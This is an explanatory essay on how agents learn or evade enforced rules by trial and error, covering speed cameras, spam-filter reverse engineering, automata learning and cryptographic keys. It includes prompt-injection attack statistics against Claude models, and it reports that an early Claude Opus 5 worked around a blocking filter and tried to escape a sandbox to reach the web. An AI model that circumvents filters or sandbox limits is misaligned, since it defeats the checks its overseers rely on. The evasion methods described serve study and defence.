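# Rules an agent can learn by trial and error and rules it cannot infer

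## What does it mean to learn a rule by testing it?

Most rules come with some way of catching violations. Cities put cameras beside roads, tax offices audit a share of returns, websites require passwords, and companies that run AI models use filters to restrict what the models do. People, firms and programs that meet such a check more than once can learn from it by trying something, seeing whether it gets through, and adjusting the next attempt. A rule that stops almost everyone on their first attempt may stop far fewer by their fiftieth. How many it still stops depends on how much each attempt reveals and whether knowing the rule helps in getting past it.

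Speed cameras are a familiar case. Marciano, Setter and Norman (2015), in *Overt vs. covert speed cameras in combination with delayed vs. immediate feedback*, had 58 students in Haifa drive the same 24-kilometre simulated road on three days. The road had ten cameras, and speeding past one cost the driver money. Where the limit was 50 km/h, the 29 students who could see the cameras drove at a median speed of 52 km/h close to a camera and 88 km/h between cameras. With practice, they slowed down more at the cameras and drove faster everywhere else, a pattern traffic researchers call the kangaroo effect.

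A simulator probably exaggerates this effect, since nobody there risks a rear-end crash, and some of the students may have mistaken the 50 zone for a 90 zone. *Impact of Speed Limit Enforcement Cameras on Speed Behavior* (Amancio, Gadda and colleagues, 2024) reports the same dip and recovery among 13 drivers over 116 trips on real roads in Curitiba, Brazil, but an average drop of only 0.69 km/h. The learning can also take years. *Adaptation of Road Users to Fixed-Location Speed Enforcement Cameras* (Kriuchkov, 2025) reports that fixed cameras on a Helsinki ring road at first cut speeds at the camera sites by about 10 km/h, but about half of that reduction was left eight years later. Cameras can still be useful after drivers have learned where they are. *Do speed cameras save lives?* (Tang, 2017) estimates that another 1,000 cameras in Great Britain would save 190 lives a year, though the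 benefit faded with distance from the camera.

### The terms

An *agent* is anyone or anything that is subject to a rule and can adapt to it, such as a driver, a firm, a program or an AI system. The *enforcer* sets the rule and runs the *check*, the procedure that determines whether an action is allowed, blocked or penalized. A *trial* is one attempt whose outcome the agent can observe. A trial on a computer system is usually called a *query*.

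*Feedback* is everything the agent can observe after a trial, and the same check can provide very different amounts of it. In Haifa, half of the drivers heard a camera shutter as they sped past a camera. The others received an email about a fine roughly two days later, without the location of the offence. Among the drivers who could not see the cameras, those who heard the shutter kept to the limit from the first day, while those who got the email drove too fast on the first day and complied afterwards. Both groups learned to obey the limit, but the hidden cameras stood in the same ten places every day, so a determined driver could in principle have used the shutter sound to map them.

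An agent is *adaptive* if it chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones. An *oracle* is a system that repeatedly answers the same kind of question, so an agent can use it as a source of information even if its owner didn't intend that. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, described a password check that takes slightly longer to reject a guess when part of the guess is right. Every wrong guess gets the same reply, but someone who times the replies and adjusts the next guess may recover the whole password piece by piece.

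A *deterministic check* always gives the same result for the same action, so one trial is enough to learn that result until the enforcer changes something. With a *randomised check*, the result, or whether a check happens at all, depends partly on chance, as with a patrol that is present only on some days. A driver who speeds past the patrol's usual spot without being stopped has learned only that the patrol was not there that morning.

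### More tries and better tries

An agent that learns nothing at all still gains from trying often. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, the chance that every try fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of getting through at least once is about 63%. That chance is about 50% with 69 tries and about 95% with 300.

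Learning, by contrast, raises *p* itself. Suppose a lock has 100 possible codes. Someone who guesses at random and forgets every guess has the 63% chance calculated above of opening it within 100 tries, but someone who crosses off each failed code is certain to open it by the hundredth. As the list of remaining codes shrinks, the chance per try rises from 1% on the first try to 2% on the fifty-first, and keeps rising. This agent uses only the least informative kind of feedback, a plain "no". If the owner picks a new code at random after every attempt, crossing off codes doesn't help, and the chance of opening the lock within 100 tries falls back to 63%.

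The formula assumes that tries are independent and all have the same chance of success, which is seldom true of real attempts. Tests of AI models against *prompt injection* give a good comparison. In these attacks, someone hides a malicious instruction in material that the model will read during a task, such as an email or a web page. The attacker is the agent here, and the model's resistance is the check. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, gives results for a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan and its partners selected from a public competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan test. The column headed "formula" shows what the formula predicts from the single-try success rate.

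| Model under attack | Success in 1 try | Tries | Formula | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Anthropic |

Repetition helped the attacker every time, but by less than the formula predicts, and rounding does not explain the gap. The gap probably arises because the average combines easy and hard targets. If one target in ten can be beaten on 10% of tries and the other nine can never be beaten, the average success rate is 1%, as in the first example. After 100 tries, the attacker has almost certainly beaten the weak target but none of the others, so the chance of success against a target picked at random is 10%, compared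 with the formula's 63%.

Something close to this happened in another of Anthropic's tests, in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. An attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, about nine of the scenarios would have had at least one success. Instead, all the successes were in one scenario, where about one in 13 attempts succeeded.

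Gray Swan's adaptive tool had refined its attacks against the same scenarios used in this test. Anthropic argues that such testing is necessary because a model may withstand every attack in a fixed collection and still fail against a new one. Anthropic reports that a single attack from the fixed collection succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, while 7% of the adaptive tool's attempts against the same model succeeded in a set of coding tasks. The scenarios also differed, so learning does not explain the whole gap.

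### Knowing a rule and getting round it

An agent has learned a rule when it can predict how the check will respond. This differs from *circumvention*, which means getting the forbidden result without the check detecting it. When the check is a visible speed camera, learning the rule makes circumvention easy, because a driver who knows where the camera is only has to brake before reaching it.

An agent's success in getting past a barrier often doesn't match its understanding of that barrier. An attacker who gets through on the eightieth random try may have no idea why that try worked, and would have to start again if the enforcer changed anything. An agent can also understand a barrier well and still be unable to get past it. Anthropic found one success and one failure while monitoring its staff's use of early versions of Opus 5. In one case, an automatic filter had wrongly blocked the model's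 work. The model ran the filter itself, narrowed down which part of its input was triggering it, and worked around that part. In another case, the same version tried to reach the web from inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, by a method resembling one that an earlier model had used successfully elsewhere. This sandbox did not have the same weakness, and the request failed. Such attempts to get around filters or network restrictions made up less than 0.01% of the model outputs that Anthropic monitored.

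### Three ways a rule can hold

An agent may experiment with a rule and still fail to get around it. It may be unable to find out what the rule is, it may know the rule but be unable to predict when the enforcer will next apply it, or it may know both and have no way to avoid the rule.

In Říčany, a town outside Prague, speed cameras trigger a ticket only when a car is more than 14 km/h over the limit, and the town does not tell drivers about this threshold. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used these cameras to trace the driving histories of more than a million cars. After a ticket, the share of a car's trips above the limit fell from 30% to 20%, and the chance of a further ticket fell by 70%. Drivers' speeds gathered just below the posted limit. If drivers had worked out the hidden threshold, their speeds would have gathered just below that instead. Drivers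 learned from a ticket that the town enforces its limits, but they learned little about where enforcement begins. Repeat offenders were an exception. They slowed down only modestly after the first ticket, got a second one and then slowed down again, which looks more like searching for the threshold.

An enforcer can hide one part of a check and display another. Ferro (2026) describes speed cameras in Bogotá that are highly visible, but drivers don't know what speed triggers a ticket, and it differs from the posted limit. Drivers can easily learn where to slow down, but learning by how much is much harder. Computer systems take concealment much further by making the check depend on a secret key, a long random value that only the enforcer knows.

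Enforcement can be unpredictable even when the rule is public. A driver may know the speed limit, the fine and even the share of days on which police patrol a certain road, and still be unable to tell whether they are there today. A hidden camera that never moves is different, because the driver could locate it with enough trials and enough feedback. If patrols are random, past trials can reveal only how likely one is. The driver can still gamble on those odds, so random inspection has to make the expected penalty for breaking the rule larger than the expected gain.

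Finally, an agent may understand a check completely and gain nothing from that knowledge. Some roads have a pair of cameras that measure each car's average speed between them. Braking only at the cameras doesn't help, so even a driver who knows exactly how the system works has no better plan for that stretch than to keep to the limit. The sandbox without the weakness is similar. But the enforcer can't easily be sure that no workaround exists, since an agent that keeps experimenting may find one that the designers overlooked.

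Enforcers can combine these protections. The European Commission (2018) reviewed research on speed enforcement and concluded that enforcement works best when it is unpredictable and difficult to avoid, and when it mixes highly visible and less visible activity over a long period.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have had a rule of thumb since the nineteenth century for how much of a system to keep secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published *La Cryptographie Militaire* in 1883, when armies were looking for a secure way to send messages by telegraph. Petitcolas (2023) recounts in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* that the article lists six requirements for a cipher system. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, and the enemy must be able to steal it without causing trouble. The third is that the key, the secret setting the correspondents share, must be easy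 to remember and to change.

*Kerckhoffs's principle* in its modern form holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Designers who follow the principle assume that attackers know the design, but they don't have to publish it. The opposite approach is "security through obscurity", where protection depends on nobody finding out how the system works.

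Petitcolas concludes more generally that every secret is a place where a system can break, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. The same reasoning applies to agents that experiment, because a check's general procedure stays the same from one trial to the next and each trial can reveal more of it. Once an agent has learned the procedure, the enforcer may have to rebuild the whole system, whereas a leaked key only needs to be replaced.

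The threshold in Říčany seems to go against this advice, since the town relies on drivers not knowing how its cameras work. One could also regard the threshold as a kind of key, because the town could change the number if a newspaper printed it. It would be a weak key, since only a couple of dozen values are plausible and a driver willing to pay for several tickets, at roughly $40 to $85 each, could narrow them down. The threshold has stayed hidden because most drivers slow down after one ticket and do not look for the exact number.

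## How many trials does it take to work out a rule?

A single hidden threshold is one of the easiest rules to find. Suppose a check allows every number up to some limit between 0 and 1,024 and blocks everything above it. An agent can start by trying 512. If 512 gets through, the limit is in the upper half of the range; if not, it is in the lower half. The agent then tries the middle of the remaining half and repeats the process. Each trial halves the range, so after ten trials the agent knows the limit to within one unit.

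This method is called *binary search*. For a range of width *G* and a desired precision *η*, it takes log₂(*G*/*η*) trials, rounded up, where log₂ of a number is how many times it must be halved to reach one. Greater precision requires few extra trials, and finding the same limit to within a thousandth of a unit takes 20 in total. No other method can guarantee a better result, because ten yes-or-no answers can form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns and each of the 1,024 possible positions needs its own.

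An agent can work out rules that combine several features almost as quickly. For example, a check might look at 20 yes-or-no features of an email, such as whether it contains a link, and flag the email only if several particular features occur together. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, but an agent with one flagged email can change one feature at a time, restoring each before changing the next. If the flag disappears, the changed feature is part of the rule. Twenty trials identify the whole rule. This is the minimum, because each of the 20 features may or may not belong to the rule, so 2²⁰ possible rules would have flagged the first email.

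Starting with a flagged email greatly reduces the number of trials. If the rule involved all 20 features, only one combination in 1,048,576 would trigger it, and an agent without an example would have to find that combination by chance. An agent that only needs to get its email delivered doesn't need all 20 trials, because it can stop at the first change that removes the flag.

### Finding one cheap way through

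*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) builds a theory on the difference between learning a rule and finding a way past it. Earlier research assumed that an attacker knows a spam filter perfectly, but Lowd and Meek asked what an attacker could discover by experiment. They called this task *adversarial classifier reverse engineering*. A classifier is a program that sorts things into classes, here "malicious" and "legitimate", and reverse engineering means working out how something operates by examining it from the outside.

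The agent in their model has an ideal action that the check flags. For a spammer, this is the email with the best sales pitch. The agent also has one example that the check allows, such as an ordinary email, and it can submit any variation it likes and see the verdict. Departing from the ideal has a cost:

*a*(*x*) = Σ *aᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*ᵃ|

Here *xᵢ* is the value of feature *i* in the action the agent tries, *xᵢ*ᵃ is its value in the ideal action, and *aᵢ* is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. For a spammer, *aᵢ* would be higher for removing the product's name from an advertisement than for removing most other words. In the simplest version every *aᵢ* equals one, so the cost is the number of words the spammer adds or disguises.

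The agent is looking for the lowest-cost action that the check allows, or one that costs at most *k* times as much. Lowd and Meek call a family of checks learnable if some method can always find such an action with "polynomially many" queries. This means the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the length of a full description of the check and the two starting examples. Going from 20 features to 40 raises the number of queries from 400 to 1,600 for a method that needs *n*² queries for *n* features, but from about a million to about a trillion for a method that needs 2ⁿ. A polynomial number of queries can still be more than anyone could send.

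Their main results concern *linear* checks, which were common in spam filtering. Such a check gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and flags the action if the total exceeds a threshold. When the features can vary continuously, the agent can turn its flagged example into its allowed one, one feature at a time, until the verdict changes. The last feature it changed must be one that matters. Starting close to that boundary, the agent can then use binary searches to measure how far each of the other features has to move before the verdict changes again. From those distances, the agent can work out the relative weights and get as close as it likes to the allowed action that best suits its purposes.

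With a linear check, an agent only needs to change one feature, the one that lowers the score most per dollar. Suppose a check gives 4 points per unit of feature A and 1 point per unit of feature B, and flags any total above 20. The agent's ideal action scores 30, so it must lose 10 points. If a unit of A costs $3 to remove and a unit of B costs $1, removing 2.5 units of A costs $7.50, while removing 10 units of B costs $10. Any mixture that removes 10 points costs an amount in between.

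Yes-or-no features are harder because the agent can't move them gradually towards the boundary. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. A feature with a tiny weight matters only if the other weights can add up to almost exactly the threshold, and deciding whether some numbers on a list add up to a given total is a well-known hard problem.

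The spammer can ignore that problem. It starts with the allowed email and counts every difference from the ideal spam as a change. It undoes any unnecessary change, and it replaces two changes with one new change wherever the filter still lets the email through. If all changes count equally, then once neither step works any more, the email has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If another email could get through with fewer than half as many, one of its changes would have to do more to get past the filter than two of the current ones, and the spammer would already have found that swap. The spammer finds a good email this way but learns only part of how the filter works.

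### The spam-filter experiment

To test this, Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. These are two standard ways of choosing the weights. The filters used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. The simulated spammer could add or remove only the words on one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words or 1,000 random words. Lowd and Meek ran each combination 1,000 times.

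| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost above the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 14% | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 11% | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 12% | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 17% | 119,000 | 646,000 |
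| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 11% | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 16% | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The number of words changed never exceeded the minimum by more than 50%, although the theory allows 100%. A thousand random words worked nearly as well as a whole dictionary and required about a tenth of the queries. But the table leaves out the runs in which the attack could not begin, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. In these runs, swapping words in the body of the email never changed its classification, because other features already determined it. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could probably have succeeded by also changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of emails, but they did not test this.

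The number of queries is harder to judge. At one email per second, 9,000 queries take two and a half hours, 261,000 take three days and the longest search takes 75 days. On a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek called the numbers reasonable and suggested sending queries in parallel. They had designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected a spammer who knew something about filters to need far fewer queries. A mail provider might well notice thousands of near-identical emails arriving at one account, but Lowd and Meek's simulated filter could not react to them.

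### Rules with no dents

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) extended the theory from linear checks to all checks whose forbidden or allowed region is *convex*. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a disc is convex and a crescent is not. With a linear check, both regions are convex. A system that allows everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour has a convex allowed region.

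If the forbidden region is convex, the agent can test budgets. Say there are 20 features, and the agent wants to know whether any allowed action costs $100 or less. It makes 40 trials, each moving one feature up or down by as much as $100 will buy. If the check blocks all 40, it must also block everything between them, because a convex region has no dents, so every allowed action must cost more than $100. If one of the 40 gets through, the agent has found an allowed action for $100 and can try a smaller budget.

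The agent then narrows down the minimum cost by binary search over budgets. If it at first knows that cost only to within a factor of 1,000, it needs ten rounds, or at most 400 trials, to get within 1% of it. Nelson and colleagues also give a method that needs fewer trials when there are many rounds, and they prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer trials than there are features, here 20.

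A convex allowed region is much harder to search. The smallest change that is allowed may combine small changes to several features, so all 40 trials could fail even though such a change exists. A randomised search still finds it with high probability, but the number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 3.2 million queries for 20 features and 10 billion for 100. Nelson and colleagues count this as efficient because it is polynomial, but few agents could send 10 billion queries to a real check.

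Mapping the entire boundary of a convex region would be harder still, because the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. Nelson and colleagues avoid this by leaving most of the boundary unexplored. Learning a linear check takes about as much effort as getting past it, but with convex checks in general, an agent that tried to learn the whole rule first might never finish.

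The result also depends on how the agent measures distance from its ideal action. The 40-trial test works because the agent adds up the changes to each feature separately. If it uses straight-line distance instead, small changes to many features at once add comparatively little to the total, and the agent has to test a vast number of directions that combine features. Nelson and colleagues prove that, with this measure and a convex forbidden region, any method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Their formula gives at least 7 million queries to get within 10% of the minimum distance with 20 features, and more than 10³⁷ with 100. The bound is much weaker if the agent can tolerate a larger excess over the minimum.

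### Rules that depend on what came before

If a phone locks after several wrong codes in a row, the effect of a wrong code depends on the codes entered before it. Computer scientists describe such a rule as a *finite automaton*, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the sequence of inputs.

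In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published a method for learning a hidden automaton with two kinds of question. A *membership question* is an ordinary yes-or-no trial that asks whether the machine accepts a particular sequence. An *equivalence question* asks whether a complete guess at the machine is right. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence that either the guess or the real machine accepts and the other rejects.

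The agent gradually learns which opening sequences lead the machine to different states. It keeps a list of openings and a list of continuations, and assumes that two openings lead to the same state as long as every listed continuation produces the same verdict after both. It uses these groups to build a guess, which it submits. A counterexample proves that the agent has grouped together two openings that lead to different states, and a binary search along the counterexample finds where they diverge. Every wrong guess therefore uncovers at least one new state, so a machine with *m* states takes at most *m* guesses.

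*Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, works through an example in which an agent learns the rule of a machine that reads a's and b's. The machine accepts a sequence if the number of b's is 3, 7, 11 and so on. It needs four states, because it only has to track the remainder when the number of b's is divided by four. The agent's first guess has one state and its second has two. The sequence "bbb" refutes both, and the third guess is correct. According to the bounds in the notes, learning a machine of this size takes at most about 55 membership questions, each asking whether the machine accepts a particular sequence, even though there are infinitely many possible sequences.

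Without equivalence questions, the same kind of machine can be almost impossible to learn. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considers a machine that accepts only one string of *n* binary digits, like a lock with one code. It has only *n* + 2 states, but each wrong code rules out only itself, so an agent restricted to yes-or-no trials may need 2ⁿ − 1 of them. For a 20-digit code, that is 1,048,575 trials to learn a machine with 22 states. An equivalence question would end the search at once, because the agent could guess that the lock never opens, and the only possible counterexample is the code.

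Enforcers seldom answer questions like that. Angluin describes a substitute, in which the agent compares its guess with the check's verdicts on randomly drawn cases and treats any disagreement as a counterexample. If a guess is wrong in more than 1% of cases, the chance that it matches the verdicts on 300 random cases is below 5%. An agent whose guess matches all 300 can therefore be fairly confident that it is right for most ordinary cases. With the lock, though, the guess "it never opens" passes this test almost every time. An agent with that guess can predict nearly every verdict correctly and still be unable to get in, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer gets through with only a rough idea of the filter.

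### What if trials cost money or answers mislead?

All these counts assume that trials are free, answers are correct, the rule stays the same and the agent knows which features matter. Lowd and Meek listed noisy answers, changing filters and unknown features as open questions. Real checks often violate several of these assumptions at once.

When blocked trials are penalized, an agent has to search differently and much more slowly, but it can still find a simple threshold. Binary search for a limit between 0 and 1,024 can run into as many as ten blocked trials. An agent allowed only one has to start at the bottom and go up one unit at a time, which may take 1,023 trials. If it is allowed two, it can take large steps until the first block and then search the last gap one unit at a time, and 45 trials are enough. If it is allowed three, 19 are enough. A driver who went 1 km/h faster on each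 trip would find the hidden threshold of the speed cameras in Říčany after fifteen trips and one ticket, but would have to wait after each trip to see whether a ticket arrived.

Trials can also reveal what the agent is doing. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues note in *Classifier Evasion* that many queries use up resources and arouse suspicion, and that spammers respond by opening several accounts or sending more slowly. The methods for convex checks are especially conspicuous because every trial is a variation on the action the agent wants to get past the check.

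Wrong answers slow a search down too. If each answer is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, finding one of *n* positions takes about

log₂ *n* / (1 − *H*(*p*))

trials on average, according to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022). *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) measures how much uncertainty the errors add. It is zero when every answer is right and one when answers are coin flips. For 1,024 positions, the ten trials become about 19 if 10% of answers are wrong, 53 if 25% are wrong and 344 if 40% are wrong. Only at 50% does the search become hopeless. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) adds a term for how sure the agent wants to be. With 10% wrong answers and a 1% risk of a wrong result, the average rises to about 24. The formulas are exact only in the limit of very large ranges, so these figures are approximate.

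An enforcer can hinder an agent's learning more with errors that don't average out. If a check always gives the same wrong answer to the same action, the agent learns nothing new by repeating it. But honest users who take that action also get the wrong answer every time.

Changing the rule limits how long an agent can use what it has learned. A provider that retrained its spam filter every night would interrupt the three-day search in Lowd and Meek's experiment but not the two-and-a-half-hour one. The longer search might still be useful, because a retrained filter may resemble the old one, though Lowd and Meek left open how much of the attacker's knowledge would carry over. Retraining on the agent's own queries is also risky. Nelson and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion* that if the enforcer labels all those queries as malicious, including the harmless ones, the filter may learn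 to block legitimate email. An attacker could cause this deliberately.

The assumption of known features is probably the hardest to satisfy. In the theory, an agent can test any combination of feature values, but a spammer has to write an email that produces them, and for some combinations no such email exists. The spam experiment suggests that partial knowledge can be enough, since a spammer who could change only 1,000 of the filter's 290,000 features usually succeeded. In the runs that never got started, the decisive features were outside the spammer's reach. An agent may also be wrong about what the check measures. A driver who tries different speeds at the second of two average-speed cameras, without knowing that they work as a pair, will sometimes get a ticket at 60 km/h and sometimes pass freely at 80. More such trials won't help until the driver thinks to record the speed between the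 cameras.

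## Which rules cannot be worked out by trials?

A computer that makes a billion trials a second can try every 20-digit binary code on a lock in about a millisecond. Each extra digit doubles the number of codes. With 128 digits there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the same computer would need about 10²² years to try them all, nearly 800 billion times the age of the universe. On average the agent would find the code in half that time, which is still far too long.

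Binary search can find a threshold among 2¹²⁸ positions in 128 trials, so the number of possible codes only partly explains why the lock is hard to open by trial and error. The lock also rejects a code with one wrong digit in the same way as a code with 128 wrong digits. If it showed which digit was the first wrong one, the agent would again need no more than about 128 trials.

### Long secrets that are easy to guess

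Cryptographers measure how hard a secret is to guess by its *entropy*. A secret picked at random from *N* equally likely values has log₂ *N* bits of entropy, so 128 coin flips give 128 bits. Six random lower-case letters give about 28 bits, and a computer making a billion guesses a second could try every combination in about a third of a second. A secret of random lower-case letters must be 28 letters long to exceed 128 bits.

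A long secret can still have very little entropy if its owner chose it predictably. A 60-letter line taken from a list of a million famous quotations has about 20 bits of entropy, no better than the 20-digit lock.

Shortly before Anthropic released a paper on lattice cryptography in November 2026, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a *hash* of its title so that he could later prove he had already known it. A hash is a short string that a public procedure computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, so anyone can check a guess by hashing it and comparing the results, but there is no practical way to work out the text from the hash. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Michael DeBono recovered the title with the AI models Gemini and Fable, essentially by guessing every plausible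 wording.

The title of a mathematics paper has to be grammatical and use the vocabulary of its field, so this one was easier to guess than 126 characters of random text, which nobody could have guessed. DeBono could also test guesses on his own computer, where nobody could limit the number of trials. If Hoskinson had added 128 random bits to the title before hashing it, guessing would have failed.

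### Functions that look like coin flips

Unlike a lock, which only has to recognise one value, many checks have to judge inputs the enforcer has never seen before, such as new messages. In principle, an enforcer could make such a rule unlearnable by flipping a coin for every possible input and recording the results in a table. An agent that had seen a million entries could not predict the next one, because each came from a separate flip. But for inputs of 128 binary digits, the table would need 2¹²⁸ rows, which nobody could store.

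In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1983), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to replace the table with a short key. A *pseudorandom function* computes an output *F*ₖ(*x*) from an input *x* and a secret key *k*. Anyone with the key can calculate any output quickly. Without the key, no efficient method can tell the outputs from coin flips, even if it chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs.

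The formal definition uses a test that queries an unknown function and then outputs either "keyed" or "coins". Let *P*₁ be the probability that it outputs "keyed" when the function is *F*ₖ with a random key, and *P*₂ the probability that it outputs "keyed" when the function is a real table of coin flips. *F* is pseudorandom if the difference |*P*₁ − *P*₂| is *negligible* for every efficient test, which means that for every constant *c*, the difference is below 1/λᶜ once the key length λ is large enough.

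Therefore, nobody can learn the function efficiently. Suppose each output is a single bit, and a learner could predict the output for a new input with 60% accuracy after studying a million outputs. A test could run this learner on the unknown function, look up the true output for the new input, and report "keyed" if the prediction was right. It would report "keyed" 60% of the time for the keyed function but only 50% of the time for coin flips, since earlier flips carry no information about a new one. This gap of ten percentage points is not negligible, so no such learner exists if the function is pseudorandom.

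As Bogdanov and Rosen explain in *Pseudorandom Functions*, the original construction needs only a generator that stretches a random string into one twice as long that still looks random. Suppose the key has 128 digits. The generator turns it into 256 digits, which the procedure splits in half. If the first digit of the input is 0, the procedure keeps the left half, and if it is 1, the right half. It feeds that half back into the generator, uses the second digit to choose again, and continues to the end of the input. The last half it keeps is the output.

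The possible paths form a tree with 2¹²⁸ end points, but following one path takes only 128 steps. The proof replaces the generator's outputs with real coin flips, one level of the tree at a time, and shows that each replacement changes the result of any efficient test by at most a negligible amount.

To make a check strict, the enforcer has to make its verdicts unpredictable and a lucky guess very unlikely. If a check allowed every action for which a one-bit output was 1, nobody could predict its verdicts, but about half of all guesses would get through.

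### A public rule with a secret key

A *message authentication code* does both. Suppose a bank's branch and its head office share a secret key *k*. With every payment order *m*, the branch sends a 128-bit tag *t* = *F*ₖ(*m*). Head office calculates *F*ₖ(*m*) for itself and carries out the order only if the two tags match. The bank could publish everything about this check except the key, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle.

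Suppose an agent has copied a million orders with their tags and wants a valid tag for a new order. To anyone without the key, that tag looks like 128 coin flips, so a guess succeeds with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ plus a negligible amount. A rejected guess rules out one tag for one order and reveals nothing useful about any other order. According to Goldreich (2003), authentication schemes built from pseudorandom functions are secure even against an attacker who chooses documents adaptively, such as one who first gets the branch to tag thousands of harmless orders of the attacker's choosing. Shorter tags give less protection. With 32 binary digits, each guess has one chance in 4.3 billion, and a million guesses at the tag for one order together have a chance of about 0.02%.

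A long key does not provide this protection by itself. If the tag were the key plus the payment amount, an agent could find a key of any length by subtraction. For example, an agent who saw an order for $100 with the tag 4,817 could subtract 100 to get the key, 4,717, and then tag an order for $900 with 5,617.

Even a sound code only prevents forged tags. An agent can copy a genuine order, tag included, and send it again, so a bank would put a serial number in each order and reject repeats. An agent might also steal the key, or exploit equipment that leaks information about it. And if a dishonest employee at the branch approves a payment, head office will receive a valid tag.

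### Ordinary-looking rules can be hard to learn too

Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions to be unpredictable. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant proved that some much more ordinary kinds of rule also include rules that can't be learned. One such kind is the *Boolean formula*, which combines yes-or-no features with "and", "or" and "not", as in "flag the email if it has a link and the sender is unknown". In their model, the agent sees randomly drawn cases with the correct verdicts and must, with high probability, produce a prediction method that is right in nearly all further cases.

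Kearns and Valiant's argument uses *public-key encryption*, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it. An agent can therefore make its own examples by choosing 0 or 1, encrypting it, and recording the encrypted text next to the digit. If it could learn the rule that connects them, it could predict the digit inside someone else's encrypted text, which would break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, no efficient learner can succeed, however it represents the rule. Kearns and Valiant showed that a fairly small Boolean formula can decrypt the text, given some extra numbers that anyone can calculate from it. They extended the result to finite automata.

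That result is consistent with Angluin's method for learning automata, because her agent could choose its own trials and submit complete guesses, while Kearns and Valiant's agent has to take whatever cases it gets. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov looked for rules that remain hard to learn even when the agent chooses its own trials. They used an encryption system that stays secure even if an attacker can have other encrypted texts decrypted first. An agent that tries the decryption rule on inputs of its choice gets the same information as this attacker, so its trials don't help it learn the rule.

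Angluin and Kharitonov proved this for Boolean formulas and several other classes of rule, including combinations of finite automata, such as a check that accepts a sequence only if every automaton in a group accepts it. An agent that chooses its trials can learn one automaton efficiently, but it may be unable to learn a large group of them acting together. The result holds if any one of three problems is hard, two of which are factoring certain large numbers and reversing RSA, a widely used form of public-key encryption.

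These theorems show that no efficient method can learn every rule in a class, but they don't show that any particular rule is hard to learn. A spam filter can be a Boolean formula and still be easy to learn, like the email rule that an agent could identify in 20 trials. An enforcer who wants a rule that is hard to learn generally has to design it that way, by building in a key.

### How a Bloom filter leaks

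Randomness that an enforcer uses without a cryptographic key can leak through its answers. Naor and Yogev (2014) studied this in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*. A *Bloom filter* is a widely used method of storing a list compactly. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) describes the standard version as a row of binary digits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions that each turn an entry into a position in the row. To add an entry, such as an email address, the program sets the digits at that entry's positions to 1. To look up an entry, it checks whether the digits at all of that entry's positions are 1.

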